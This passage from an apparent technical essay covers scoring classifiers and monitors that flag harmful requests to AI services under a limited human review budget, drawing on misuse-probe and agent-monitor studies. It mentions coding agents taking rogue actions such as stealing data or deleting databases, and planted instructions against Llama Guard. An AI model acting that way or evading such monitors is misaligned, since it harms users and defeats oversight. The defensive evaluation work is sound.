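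Designs also differ in which requests they send to the second stage. McKenzie and colleagues send the requests with scores closest to the median to a language model. This makes sense on their test sets, where half of the items are high-stakes and the difficult cases are near the middle. In real traffic, the median request is almost certainly harmless. If the service used this rule with classifier B and sent the middle 10% to the second stage, the language model would read a million requests, about one of them harmful, and would skip all the highest-scoring requests.

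Kramár and colleagues clear requests that score below a lower threshold, flag those above an upper one, and let Gemini 2.5 Flash decide the rest. With about 8% of requests going to Flash, the combination had a lower error than either classifier alone, although the error bars are wide. For a review queue, the requests above the upper threshold are also worth scoring a second time, because their order determines which ones people read.

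A second stage can also add very little. *CT0* (2026) describes a cybersecurity model with a fast first stage that caught 88.9% of harmful requests at a false-positive rate of 6.7%. Sending the uncertain cases, about a third of all inputs, to a slower classifier raised the capture rate to 94.4% and the false-positive rate to 14.8%. Lowering the first stage's threshold instead gave a capture rate of 95.5% and a false-positive rate of 16.2%, nearly the same trade-off without the extra computation.

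### Which results can go on a capture-rate curve

To place a result on the curve, a reader needs the capture rate and the false-positive rate at the same threshold. Some classifiers have only one such point. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, asked general-purpose language models whether each prompt was harmful. GPT-4, now an old model, caught 86.8% of harmful prompts at a false-positive rate of 1.5%. Because it answered only yes or no, about 150,000 of the day's requests would tie for first place, and a team reading 1,000 of them at random each day would find a harmful one roughly every other day.

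Other classifiers produce scores, but a single published point gives only a range for the number of harmful requests the team would find. The low end is for a random order within the flagged group, and the high end is for a perfect order.

| Result | Capture rate and false-positive rate | Flagged per day | Harmful requests found in 1,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pramod and colleagues, Gemma monitor, first group | 94% at up to 10% | up to 1,000,000 | 0.1 to 94 |
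| Mariaccia and colleagues, GPT-4 | 87% at 1.5% | 150,000 | 0.6 |
| McKenzie and colleagues, best probe | 43% at 1% | 100,000 | 0.4 to 43 |
| McKenzie and colleagues, best language model | 55% at 1% | 100,000 | 0.5 to 55 |
| Gao, high-stakes inputs | 64% at 0.66% | 66,000 | 1 to 64 |
| Kramár and colleagues, variant probe, strict threshold | 79% at 0.04% | 4,100 | 19 to 79 |

The last range is the narrowest relative to its size, but it still includes both classifier A, with 60, and classifier B, with 20. Two points from the same classifier would narrow it further. The two rows for the variant probe in the earlier table may not come from the same classifier, because Kramár and colleagues trained each probe 100 times and kept the version with the lowest weighted error. With different weights, they could have kept a different version.

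Anthropic's 0.05% is a share of all traffic, so it gives a position on the horizontal axis directly, but nobody knows how many harmful requests that traffic contained. Cunningham and colleagues report that people paid to attack the system found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. This is good evidence that the system is hard to defeat, but it doesn't measure the share of harmful requests the system catches.

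The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) gives a false-positive rate of 0.01% for one probe's judgements of a model's answers, averaged over five harmless datasets. This rate would produce about 1,000 false alarms a day, enough to fill the whole review budget. The report's detection results are AUCs from different test sets, so they don't show what share of harmful requests the probe would catch at this false-positive rate.

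Drawing a full curve requires the score of every item. Pramod and colleagues stored all their scores and plan to release them so that other researchers can apply any threshold. Ties would still be common, because most of their monitors' scores are averages of five ratings from 1 to 10, which can take only 46 different values.

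## Scores that count only what reviewers can reach

Classifier A finds three times as many harmful requests as classifier B within the review budget, but the AUC and the accuracy ratio (AR) are both higher for B because they average over the whole list. Fraud investigators, search engineers and drug chemists have the same problem, and each field has its own scores for the top of a ranked list, though several are the same score under different names.

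### The capture rate at the budget

The simplest score is C(b), the capture rate at the budget. It is 60% for classifier A and 20% for classifier B, regardless of the shape of their curves beyond the budget.

Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, found a case in which C(b) separates two rankings that the AUC does not. They ranked language models' answers to maths problems with the most likely errors first. One ranking used the model's own judgement of whether its answer was correct, and the other used a probe that read the model's activations while it judged. For Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, on a set of school maths problems, the judgement had an AUC of 0.873 and the probe 0.858, a gap that chance could explain. But the 5% of answers that the probe ranked as most suspicious contained 40% of all errors, compared with 31% for the judgement. At a budget of 20%, the difference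 was no longer clear.

Gulati and Wunder also report how many of the unreviewed answers are wrong. In the notation used here, that share is

π(1 − C(b)) / (1 − b)

In the running example, 1 in 250,000 unread requests would be harmful with classifier A and 1 in 125,000 with classifier B, compared with 1 in 100,000 if nobody reviewed anything. Once π and b are fixed, the capture rate determines this share, so reporting both adds no evidence. The share is also harder to interpret than the capture rate when harm is rare, because all three shares look negligible.

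### Normalised capture

Dividing the capture rate by the perfect ranker's ceiling separates the quality of the ranking from the size of the team:

normalised capture = C(b) / min(1, b/π)

In counts, this is the number of harmful requests found divided by the number of reviews or the total number of harmful requests, whichever is smaller.

If there are fewer reviews than harmful requests, b is below π and the formula becomes C(b) × π/b, which is precision. If there are more reviews than harmful requests, the divisor is 1 and the formula gives the capture rate, or recall. When the two numbers are equal, π/b is 1, so precision, recall and normalised capture are all the same.

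The table gives one example of each, using classifier A and 100 harmful requests. As before, we assume that A's curve is straight up to 1,000 reviews, so its 60 harmful requests are spread evenly through the queue.

| Reviews a day | Harmful requests found | Capture rate | Highest possible capture rate | Precision | Normalised capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 3% | 50% | 6% | 6% |
| 100 | 6 | 6% | 100% | 6% | 6% |
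| 1,000 | 60 | 60% | 100% | 6% | 60% |

Search engineers call the same score capped recall. *BEIR* (2021), a benchmark for search systems, introduces it with a query that has 500 relevant documents. A system that returns 100 documents, all relevant, has a recall of only 0.2, which the paper calls unintuitive. Capped recall divides by 100 instead of 500 and gives 1. When the number of documents checked equals the number of relevant ones, the score is R-precision, an older measure. *A Sequential Decision Framework for Evaluating LLM-Guided Search* (2026) explains that this cutoff avoids applying one fixed budget to topics with very different numbers of relevant documents, but that it can't be used as a stopping rule because it requires knowing in advance how many documents are relevant.

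Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, divide the share of checked cards that are fraudulent by the highest share possible that day. This is normalised capture again, and they introduced it for days with fewer fraudulent cards than checks.

The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Precision top-k metrics* shows why the division helps, using a week of simulated transactions. Investigators check 100 transactions a day, and find 26 of 55 frauds on the first day and 19 of 41 on the last. Normalised capture barely changes, from 47% to 46%, while precision drops from 26% to 19%, largely because there was less fraud to find on the last day. The Handbook's *Real-world data* describes a case where fraudulent cards outnumber checks, with 200 to 350 to find and 100 checks a day. A simple decision tree found about 10 a day, a capture rate of 3% to 5%. A perfect ranker could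 have caught only 29% to 50%, so the tree's normalised capture was 10%.

The same limit applies to checking language models' answers. *Risk Is Not Review Value* measures the share of wrong answers that nobody reviews, which is one minus the capture rate. This share cannot fall below 1 − B/W, where B here is the number of reviews and W is the number of wrong answers, which is larger than B. The paper's main test had 144 reviews for 360 wrong answers, so at least 60% had to go unreviewed. Ranking by risk left 60.5% unreviewed. It therefore captured 39.5% of the wrong answers out of a possible 40%, a normalised capture of 99%.

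Dividing the capture rate by its ceiling can reverse a ranking. Gulati and Wunder tested their probe on six combinations of model and dataset, always with 5% of answers reviewed. It caught 48.7% of Gemma 3's errors on the school problems, the highest rate of the six, and 10.1% of Llama 3.1's errors on a harder set, the lowest. But only 6.1% of Gemma's answers were wrong, compared with 49.4% of Llama's, so reviewing 5% of answers could catch at most about 82% of Gemma's errors and 10.1% of Llama's. Normalised capture was therefore 59% for Gemma, the lowest of the six, and practically 100% for Llama, the highest.

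Some of Llama's advantage comes from its high error rate. A random ranker's normalised capture equals b or π, whichever is larger, so random review would have scored 49% on Llama's answers and 6% on Gemma's. Normalised capture corrects for the ceiling but not for this difference in random scores. The random score hardly matters when harmful requests are as rare as in the running example, where it is 0.01%.

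### The truncated accuracy ratio

The capture rate at the budget ignores the order of requests within the queue. One classifier could put its 60 harmful requests in the first 60 places and another could put them in the last 60 of 1,000, and both would score 60%. Equal scores are right if reviewers read the whole queue every day and nothing in it is urgent, but the first classifier is better if harm may happen within hours or reviewers sometimes don't finish the queue.

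The truncated accuracy ratio takes this order into account. It is calculated like the ordinary AR, but only from the part of the plot between 0 and b. The area under the diagonal there is b²/2, so

truncated AR = (area under C up to b − b²/2) / (P(b) − b²/2)

P(b) is the area under the perfect ranker's curve up to b. While that curve is rising, the area is a triangle:

P(b) = b²/(2π), for b up to π

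Once the curve is level, the area is a triangle of π/2 plus a rectangle of b − π:

P(b) = b − π/2, for b above π

Dividing each area by b gives the average capture rate over budgets from zero to b, which is easier to picture. For budgets of up to 1,000 reviews in the running example, this average is 30% for A, 10% for B, 95% for the perfect ranker and 0.005% for the random one. A's truncated AR is therefore (30 − 0.005)/(95 − 0.005), or 0.32, and B's is 0.11, although B has the higher full AR.

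Setting b to 1 gives the ordinary AR. The numerator becomes the area under the whole curve minus ½, and the denominator becomes 1 − π/2 − ½, or (1 − π)/2, as in the earlier proof.

Truncated AR gives full weight to a harmful request in first place, half weight to one in the middle of the queue, and almost none to one in last place. Classifier C from the discussion of precision-recall curves puts ten harmful requests in the first ten places and ranks the other 90 at random. B and C both have a truncated AR of 0.105, although reviewers would find 20 harmful requests with B and 10 with C. B is therefore better for a team that finishes its queue every day.

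If a curve is a straight line as far as the budget, as with A and B, the capture rate determines the truncated AR, which therefore adds no information. Tied scores also produce straight stretches. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026), on language models that grade text, compares ways of choosing which grades to check at seven budgets from 1% to 20%. It warns that when items come at random from one fixed group, capture rises steadily across budgets because of the sampling, so the rise should not be read as a series of separate confirmations.

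Some scores similar to the truncated AR leave out one or both corrections. *ADSAGE* (2020), on detecting malicious employees, averages recall over daily budgets up to a maximum, without dividing by the perfect ranker's average. *Needle in a Haystack* (Chatterjee, Basic and colleagues, 2026) ranks cells from a microscope slide so that an expert can look at 400 out of perhaps 100,000, and adds up recall over the first 400 places. With two abnormal cells in the test set, a perfect ranking would score 399.5. With 396 abnormal cells it would score only 202.5, because recall cannot reach 1 before place 396. Sums from test sets with different numbers of abnormal cells are therefore not comparable until each is divided by its maximum.

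Chatterjee and colleagues use plain recall within the first 400 as their main score. They shuffled the images for the expert check so that reviewers would not concentrate on the ones at the top, which meant that order within the set had no effect.

Unlike the full AR, the truncated AR depends on prevalence, since the same review share covers a different part of the ROC curve when harmful items are more common. At a review share of 0.01% on a large test set that is 10% harmful, A's truncated AR would be 0.998 and B's 0.995, because nearly everything at the top of either list would be harmful. A developer therefore has to redraw the curve with the service's own π before truncating it.

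### Partial areas under the ROC curve

Medical statisticians dealt with irrelevant parts of the ROC curve decades ago. In 1989 Donna McClish proposed measuring the area only over a chosen range of false-positive rates, known as the partial AUC. If the range runs from 0 to f, a perfect classifier's partial area is f and a random one's is f²/2. These values are inconvenient to read, so McClish also rescaled the area:

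standardised partial AUC = ½ × (1 + (partial AUC − f²/2) / (f − f²/2))

A random ranker then scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1, as with the ordinary AUC. The user has to choose f, and the score gives equal weight to every false-positive rate up to f and none to higher rates.

That choice can decide whether A or B scores higher. A scores higher when f is 0.01% (0.66 versus 0.55) or 1% (0.80 versus 0.77), but B scores higher when f is 10% (0.93 versus 0.80).

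*Benchmark of Data Preprocessing Methods for Imbalanced Classification* set f equal to each dataset's imbalance, the ratio of rare to common cases, and described the choice as arbitrary. It compared 16 ways of rebalancing training data with leaving the data unchanged. The average rank of leaving the data unchanged worsened from 6.8 by the full AUC to 10.9 by the partial AUC, while that of randomly discarding common cases improved from 9.8 to 5.8. This rule for setting f is based on prevalence and ignores how many reviewers are available. In the running example, it would put f at 0.001%, or about 100 false alarms a day, though the team could read ten times as many.

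It is better to choose f based on the review budget. When reviews far outnumber harmful requests, nearly every review goes to a harmless request, so f can be set equal to b. *Facade* (2024), which describes a system Google tested for catching insiders who misuse its data, treats f and b as interchangeable. The paper uses the ROC curve at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 to show that analysts who audited 1 in 100,000 events would have found four events from a simulated attack. It focuses on such low false-positive rates because a single detected event would start an investigation that could uncover the rest.

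The substitution fails when harmful requests outnumber reviews. Suppose the service received 5,000 harmful requests a day and still had 1,000 reviews. An f of 0.01% would admit about 1,000 harmless requests plus all the harmful ones ranked above them, as many as 6,000 requests. The partial AUC would then count harmful requests that nobody reads, and it would count the most of them for the best classifiers. The truncated AR avoids this because its limit is on reviews.

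### Enrichment and BEDROC in drug screening

Drug chemists use computers to rank large libraries of compounds, then test the few highest-ranked ones in the laboratory. They call the task of ranking active compounds high enough to be tested "early recognition".

Their simplest measure is the enrichment factor. *Structure-Based Virtual Screening* defines it as the number of active compounds in a chosen fraction of the list, divided by the number a random search would find there. This is the lift, C(b)/b. Its maximum is 1/b when b is above the share of active compounds, and 1/π when b is below it. Dividing the enrichment factor by its maximum gives normalised capture. The user chooses the fraction, often 1%, and every active compound inside it counts equally.

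At the usual 1% cutoff, here 100,000 requests a day, the enrichment factor is about 60 for classifier A and 90 for classifier B. A developer who copied that cutoff from a chemistry paper would therefore choose B, which is the wrong classifier.

*Estimation of the applicability domain of kernel-based machine learning models* lists two drawbacks of the enrichment factor. It is insensitive to order inside the chosen fraction, and it ignores everything below. Truchon and Bayly (2007), in *Evaluating Virtual Screening Methods*, proposed a score with no sharp cut-off, called BEDROC (Boltzmann-enhanced discrimination of ROC). Each active compound gets a weight of

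e^(−αx)

where x is its position as a share of the list. The weight is 1 at the top and shrinks steadily further down. BEDROC adds up the weights and rescales the total, so that the best possible ranking scores 1 and the worst scores 0.

The user chooses α, and 1/α is roughly the fraction of the list that matters. *Identification of Potent Acetylcholinesterase Inhibitors as New Candidates for Alzheimer Disease* compares α values of 8, 20 and 160.9, which put about 80% of the total weight on the first 20%, 8% and 1% of the list respectively, and concludes that 20 is acceptable for screening. In the running example, the first 8% of the list is 800,000 requests a day. For 1/α to equal the review share, α would have to be 10,000.

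According to *Evaluating the performance of drug-repurposing technologies*, BEDROC is also the probability that an active compound ranks ahead of a position drawn at random from an exponential distribution, provided that α times the share of active compounds is far below 1. For a misuse queue, this makes it close to the average capture rate of a team whose budget varies at random around 1/α, with small budgets more likely than large ones. At an α of 10,000, α times the share of harmful requests is 0.1, which is probably small enough. The Alzheimer's study had 39 active compounds among 939, so even at an α of 20 the product was about 0.8, which is not far below 1.

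The review in *Structure-Based Virtual Screening* cites an objection by Anthony Nicholls, who found that BEDROC and the ordinary AUC correlate in simulated screening and concluded that the ROC curve is enough. But the correlation depends on BEDROC's α, and two scores that correlate across many methods can still rank a particular pair of methods differently.

The table puts the scores side by side for classifiers A and B.

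| Score | Setting | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture rate | 1,000 reviews | 60% | 20% |
| Truncated AR | 1,000 reviews | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Standardised partial AUC | false-positive rate up to 0.01% | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Standardised partial AUC | false-positive rate up to 10% | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Enrichment factor | first 0.01% of the list | 6,000 | 2,000 |
| Enrichment factor | first 1% of the list | 60 | 90 |
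| BEDROC | α = 10,000 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| BEDROC | α = 20 | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Ordinary AR | whole list | 0.60 | 0.89 |

Whether A or B does better depends more on a score's setting than on its formula. A does better on every score when the setting matches the review budget, and B does better when the setting comes from a field with shorter lists or more reviewers.

For most review teams, the capture rate at the budget is the best main score because it describes what the team will find and is easy to explain to a manager. Normalised capture is worth adding when harmful requests may outnumber reviews. The truncated AR is useful mainly for comparing classifiers with similar capture rates when finding harm early in the day has some value. BEDROC is harder to explain, and it gives almost the same weight to a request just outside the queue as to one just inside, which is reasonable only if the budget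 is uncertain.

### When the number of harmful requests is unknown

All the normalised scores require π, or at least the number of harmful requests in the data, which a developer rarely knows for real traffic. Critics in information retrieval have made this objection to a family of measures. *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval* (2022) argues that a score should reflect how people plausibly use a list of results, and a person looking at the list cannot know how many relevant documents exist elsewhere.

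How serious this problem is depends on whether harmful requests outnumber reviews. If they clearly do, normalised capture is just precision, which reviewers can measure by reading the queue. If reviews outnumber harmful requests, the score is the capture rate, and an error in π directly causes an error in the score. Suppose reviewers find 60 harmful requests using classifier A. The capture rate is 60% if there were 100 harmful requests that day, but 30% if there were 200.

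A developer can choose between two classifiers without knowing the total number of harmful requests. If both classifiers rank the same traffic, and reviewers find 60 harmful requests in A's top 1,000 and 20 in B's, A scores higher whatever the total is. Both counts are divided by the same total, so the developer can compare the classifiers by reporting the counts alone.

Some researchers replace the unknown total with one they can count. *Efficient GPU Retrieval for Semantic Search* (2026) calculates capped recall for a system that returns profiles in answer to a query. The score is the number of relevant profiles in the first ten results divided by the number in the same model's first 100, with the divisor capped at ten. This can reward a bad ranking. A model with only one relevant profile in its first 100 scores 1 if that profile is in the first ten, while a model with ten relevant profiles,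 six of them in the first ten, scores 0.6. The paper acknowledges that the score does not measure recall over the whole collection. A misuse team that counted only the harmful requests in its own queue would have a worse version of this problem, because its capture rate would always be 100%.

### Comparing and averaging over budgets

Scores for different budgets are not comparable, even after normalising. Classifier A's truncated AR is 0.06 for 50 reviews, 0.32 for 1,000, 0.57 for 10,000 and 0.60 for the whole list, though the ranking is the same each time. A developer who reported 0.32 one year and 0.57 the next might have hired more reviewers without improving the classifier.

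For a well-ordered ranking, normalised capture is lowest when the number of reviews equals the number of harmful requests. With fewer reviews, the team reads only the top of the list, where precision is highest. With more, it can review some harmless requests and still reach every harmful one. *Risk Is Not Review Value* kept the budget at 20% of answers and varied the share of wrong answers, and its data fit this pattern. Converted to normalised capture, its results for ranking by risk fall from 85% when 5% of the answers are wrong to 72% when 20% are, then rise to 90% when 30% are. A rise or a fall in prevalence can therefore make the same classifier look either better or worse.

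Even one team rarely has exactly one budget. People take holidays, some cases take longer to read, and traffic varies. Instead of choosing a single b, a developer can list the budgets the team is likely to have and average the capture rates, giving each budget a weight equal to how often it occurs:

average capture = w₁C(b₁) + w₂C(b₂) + …

The weights add up to 1. Suppose the team can read 1,000 requests on each weekday and 400 on each weekend day, with the same traffic every day. A's capture rate is 60% on weekdays and 24% at weekends, which averages 50% over the week. B's rates are 20% and 8%, which average 17%. The truncated AR is also an average over budgets, but it gives a budget of ten reviews the same weight as one of 1,000, even though this team never has a budget of ten.

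If nobody knows the future budget, the developer has to choose a range of budgets to average over, and a wide range has the same problem as the full AR. Suppose the developer may later pay for a language model to read more of the queue, so the budget could be anywhere from 1,000 to 100,000. If every budget in that range is equally likely, A averages 60% and B 55%, but half of those budgets are above 50,000. If each tenfold increase in the budget gets equal weight instead, B's average drops to about 34% while A's stays at 60%. If the upper limit rises to 200,000 and every budget is again equally likely, B averages 73% and overtakes A. Developers should therefore set the range and the weights before they see the results, because otherwise they could choose a range that favors either classifier.

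When the budget has not been set, the curve may be more useful than any average. *Deep Learning for Unsupervised Insider Threat Detection in Structured Cybersecurity Data Streams* (2017) plots recall against the daily number of investigations. One of its models reached 90% recall with a budget of 250 investigations a day and 100% with 425, so finding the last tenth of the cases would take up to 175 more a day.

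## Estimating the curve from test data

A developer can't draw the service's capture-rate curve from real traffic, because nobody has labelled a full day of it. The developer has to estimate the curve from a test set, which usually contains a much higher proportion of harmful requests. Correcting for that difference takes one line of arithmetic, but it is harder to know whether the test items resemble real requests and whether there are enough of them.

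### Correcting for the test set's prevalence

A capture-rate curve depends on prevalence, so a curve drawn directly from a test set that is half harmful gives the wrong capture rate at every realistic budget. To correct it, the developer measures TPR and FPR at each threshold and recalculates the horizontal position, x, using the service's prevalence, π. The height of each point stays the same.

*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors that watch coding agents for "rogue" actions, such as stealing data or deleting a database. Its main test used 108 rogue runs and 108 clean ones. The best monitor, GPT-4.1-mini with instructions to judge each step, flagged 95.4% of the rogue runs and 5.6% of the clean ones. Its point on the capture-rate curve is therefore at 50.5% of all runs flagged and 95.4% of rogue runs caught, very close to a perfect ranker, which would catch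 every rogue run by flagging 50%. At the same rates, in a service where 1 run in 100,000 is rogue, the monitor would flag about 5.6% of all runs, while a perfect ranker would flag only 0.001%.

Felicia and colleagues did not report precision from the balanced set. They recalculated it for their larger collection of 7,935 runs, 8.1% of them rogue, and got 60%. At 1 in 100,000 the same calculation gives

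precision = (0.00001 × 0.954) / (0.00001 × 0.954 + 0.99999 × 0.056) ≈ 0.00017

or about 0.02%. With ten million runs a day, the monitor would flag about 560,000, of which 95 would be rogue.

| Share of runs that are rogue | Precision | Alerts per rogue run |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 1.1 |
| 8.1% | 60% | 1.7 |
| 1% | 15% | 6.8 |
| 0.1% | 1.7% | 60 |
| 0.001% | 0.02% | 5,900 |

Felicia and colleagues call 8.1% realistic, and even conservative, because other benchmarks report failure rates of 24% to 82%. But researchers build such benchmarks largely to provoke failures, so those rates are weak evidence of how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (Brabec, Komárek and colleagues, 2020) suggests plotting precision against prevalence on a logarithmic axis, so that readers can look up the precision at their own service's prevalence.

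The formula is Bayes' theorem, and ignoring it can cause large errors. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, ran one detector of sudden market moves on three sets of dates and used official calendars to check which dates had an economic announcement. Announcements fell on 100%, 82% and 10.5% of the dates, and the detector's precision was 100%, 91% and 18.3%, respectively. Averaging the precision on the first two sets gives an estimate of 95.5% for the third, whereas the formula gives 17.7%.

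That was a fairly easy test of the formula, because Huang and colleagues used the last set's own capture rate, 66%, and a false-positive rate they had derived mathematically. The formula would still have given about 20% with the average capture rate from the other two sets. Huang and colleagues could not have measured a false-positive rate on the set in which every date was real, because it contained no negative cases.

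Some researchers instead discard items until the test set has the real prevalence. At 1 in 100,000 this is impractical, because a test set with 100 harmful requests would need ten million labelled harmless ones, a full day's traffic. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) makes the same objection for a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000, and recommends adjusting precision with the formula.

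Discarding items also wastes information. Brabec and colleagues tested a program that finds pictures of agama lizards in a collection where 1 picture in 1,000 shows one. To get its precision-recall curve at a prevalence of 1 in 100, they could keep every picture and use the formula, or discard pictures without agamas at random until 5,000 remained. When they repeated the discarding 30 times, the curves differed considerably because each depended on which pictures they had kept.

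### What the correction assumes

The correction changes only the proportions of harmful and harmless items. It assumes that scores within each group are distributed the same way in the test data as in the service's requests. *Confidence bands and hypothesis tests for hit enrichment curves* (Ash and Hughes-Oliver, 2022) describes how drug-screening benchmarks violate this assumption, and misuse benchmarks can violate it in the same ways.

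The active compounds in a drug benchmark are often variations on a few chemical structures, while a real library is more varied. Harmful test requests can lack variety in the same way if a few red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) or a language model wrote them. In StepShield, GPT-4o and Claude 3 wrote the runs from a catalogue of 127 incident patterns. Felicia and colleagues explain that companies can't release their real logs and that genuine rogue runs are too rare for statistical analysis. They acknowledge that the written runs are cleaner than real logs, so the 95.4% may not hold in a live service.

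The capture rate can vary widely between kinds of harm. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3, Meta's open model for labelling text as safe or unsafe, flagged 85% of a curated set of violations but only 54% of AgentDojo's planted instructions. The false-positive rates were almost equal, at 9% and 10%. Adjusting π can't predict such a drop, because π doesn't affect the height of the curve.

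Harmless test items can be too easy to distinguish from harmful ones. Ash and Hughes-Oliver describe drug benchmarks whose inactive compounds differ from the active ones in simple physical and chemical properties, so almost any method can separate them. Medical researchers have the same problem when they recruit patients and healthy volunteers separately. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, the patients then tend to be unusually ill and the volunteers unusually healthy. The article cites a review of 184 studies in which this design overestimated tests' performance about threefold.

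Dropping ambiguous items, as McKenzie and colleagues did, makes a misuse test easier in this way because some of those items are hard negatives. Suppose that 0.1% of the service's harmless requests, or 10,000 a day, are hard negatives, and that 8% of them score above classifier A's cutoff. Then 800 of the 940 harmless requests in the queue are hard negatives. A test set without hard negatives would give a false-positive rate of 0.0014% instead of 0.0094%, and a predicted precision of 30% instead of 6%.

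A test can also be too hard. StepShield's 108 clean runs used the same tasks as its rogue runs, while 91% of the clean runs in the larger collection came from unrelated tasks. If the unrelated runs are easier to recognize as clean, the monitor's precision on that collection would be higher than the 60% that Felicia and colleagues calculated.

Some drug benchmarks use untested compounds as their inactive examples, so a few of those may be active. Misuse researchers take a similar risk when they use ordinary traffic as their harmless examples, as Cunningham and colleagues did when setting thresholds on WildChat. At the running example's prevalence, a sample of 1,000,000 requests contains about 10 harmful ones. That is a negligible share of the sample, but a good classifier gives those requests some of the highest scores, in the range the developer needs to measure.

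With classifier A, about 100 requests in the sample would score above the cutoff, 6 of them harmful. Counting all 100 as false positives would raise the estimated false-positive rate only from 0.0094% to 0.01%. The error is larger for a better classifier. If a classifier flagged 6 of the 10 harmful requests and only 6 harmless ones, counting all 12 as false positives would double its estimated false-positive rate and lower its estimated precision from 50% to 33%. With a perfect ranker, a developer who counted this way and tried to allow one false alarm per million requests would set the threshold too high to catch nine of the ten harmful requests.

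The developer can avoid this problem by treating the share of all traffic that scores above a threshold as x, not FPR. If the sample comes from the service itself, that share is the correct horizontal position, and the developer can measure it without labels or an estimate of π. The height still comes from harmful test items. The developer needs π only to calculate precision.

Wrong labels among the requests labelled harmful distort the curve's height. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes an open misuse classifier, reviews 1,420 cases in which the classifier disagreed with the benchmarks' labels. It judges that 77% of the apparent misses were harmless requests mislabelled as harmful, while 3% of the apparent false alarms were mislabelled. If a classifier misses 100 of 1,000 requests labelled harmful, and 77 of those 100 are really harmless, its capture rate is 97.5%, not 90%. Checking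 only the disagreements can never lower a classifier's score, because it leaves uncorrected every case in which the classifier and a wrong label agree.

Test items can also overlap with training items. Gao found that 207 of the 969 requests in the published test set for predicting refusals were also in its training set. The combined monitor captured 71% at the 5% threshold on the other 762 requests and 72% on the full set, so the overlap made little difference.

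### Sampling error on each axis

Even a representative test set may be too small. Suppose a test set has 1,000 harmful and 9,000 harmless items, reweighted to match the service. Each harmless item then represents about 1,100 of the day's requests, more than the team can review. The whole curve within the budget therefore depends on whether any harmless item happened to get a very high score.

The vertical error comes from the number of harmful items. If a classifier captures a share p of n harmful items, the standard error is

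√(p(1 − p)/n)

and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way. With 100 harmful items and a capture rate of 60%, the standard error is 4.9 percentage points and the interval is roughly 50% to 70%. With 10 harmful items, the interval extends about 30 points either way.

When harm is rare, the horizontal error comes almost entirely from the harmless items. Among N harmless items, a false-positive rate f produces about N·f false positives. For small f, the standard error is about √(N·f) items, so the relative error is

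1/√(N·f)

Estimating a false-positive rate with a relative error of 10% requires 100 false positives. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, that takes about 1,000,000 harmless items, and halving the error would take 4,000,000. Brabec and colleagues give the example of measuring a rate of 1 in 1,000 on 10,000 negative items, which yields only about 10 false positives and a relative error of about 32%.

When nearly all alerts are false, this relative error carries over almost unchanged to precision, because precision is then close to π × TPR/FPR. StepShield's 5.6% false-positive rate comes from 6 false alarms in 108 clean runs, with a 95% interval of about 2.6% to 11.6%. Even if the capture rate and the 8.1% base rate are exactly right, precision could be anywhere from 42% to 76%. Brabec and colleagues prove that if TPR and FPR are each within 10% of their measured values, the range of possible precision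 is at most 10 percentage points wide at any prevalence. With a capture rate of 60% known to within 10% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% known only to within 50%, the range can be 31 points wide.

For a team with a fixed budget, an error in the curve's horizontal position also causes an error in the capture rate. Suppose the curve has a slope of 6,000 around the budget, as classifier A's does just below 1,000 reviews. With a million harmless items, a review share of 0.01% has a standard error of 0.001 percentage points. Multiplying by the slope gives a standard error of 6 points in the capture rate. Combining this with the 4.9-point standard error from 100 harmful items gives a total standard error of nearly 8 points and a 95% interval from about 45% to 75%.

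All these figures are valid only if the test items are independent. A hundred harmful requests written from ten templates can provide little more information than ten independent ones. Gao allowed for this in the high-stakes test by resampling whole medical specialties instead of single inputs. At the 5% threshold, the 26-point gain from adding activations then had a 95% interval from 15 to 43 points. At the 10% threshold, the gain was 8 points, and its interval included zero.

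Intervals calculated separately at each budget are also too narrow to cover the whole curve. If a developer draws 95% intervals at 25 budgets, the chance that at least one misses the true value is higher than 5%. Ash and Hughes-Oliver recommend a wider band, calculated by simulation so that it contains the true curve at all the chosen budgets 95% of the time. For small counts, they first add two imaginary captured items and two missed ones, which keeps the band from being far too narrow. A team that has already set its budget needs only the interval at that budget.

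### The fewest harmless items that can set a threshold

A developer may only need confidence that the false-positive rate stays below some limit α, not a precise estimate of it. Gao gives the minimum number of harmless items needed for this.

Suppose the developer scores m independent harmless items and puts the threshold at the highest score among them. The threshold is too low if more than a share α of all harmless traffic scores above it. That can happen only if none of the m items came from the highest-scoring share α of harmless traffic. Each item misses that part with probability 1 − α, so all of them miss it with probability (1 − α)^m. To keep this probability at or below δ,

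m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), a limit α of 10% needs 29 harmless items, 5% needs 59, and 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000. When α is small, the number needed is close to 3/α.

Gao's fourth setting, which used a web-browsing agent, had only 23 independent harmless groups. That was too few even for the 10% limit, so Gao set no threshold. A monitor without a threshold raises no false alarms, but Gao does not count that as a success.

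The minimum sample is enough to set a threshold, but that threshold has to be as high as the highest score of any harmless item in the sample, so a single odd request can push it above the scores of most harmful requests. More data allows a lower threshold at the same confidence. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, about 170,000 harmless items allow ten of them to score above the threshold, and about 1,200,000 allow a hundred. The guarantee covers only traffic like the sample, which is why Gao's 10% thresholds could still produce too many false alarms on AgentDojo.

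### Comparing two classifiers on the same items

The AUC and the accuracy ratio also have sampling errors, which depend mostly on the number of rare cases. Engelmann and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for one credit-scoring model on all their later company records and on four small samples.

| Defaults | Non-defaults | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 825 | about 200,000 | 0.812 | 0.800–0.824 |
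| 100 | 400 | 0.838 | 0.798–0.877 |
| 50 | 450 | 0.813 | 0.769–0.858 |
| 20 | 480 | 0.859 | 0.786–0.933 |
| 10 | 490 | 0.872 | 0.751–0.994 |

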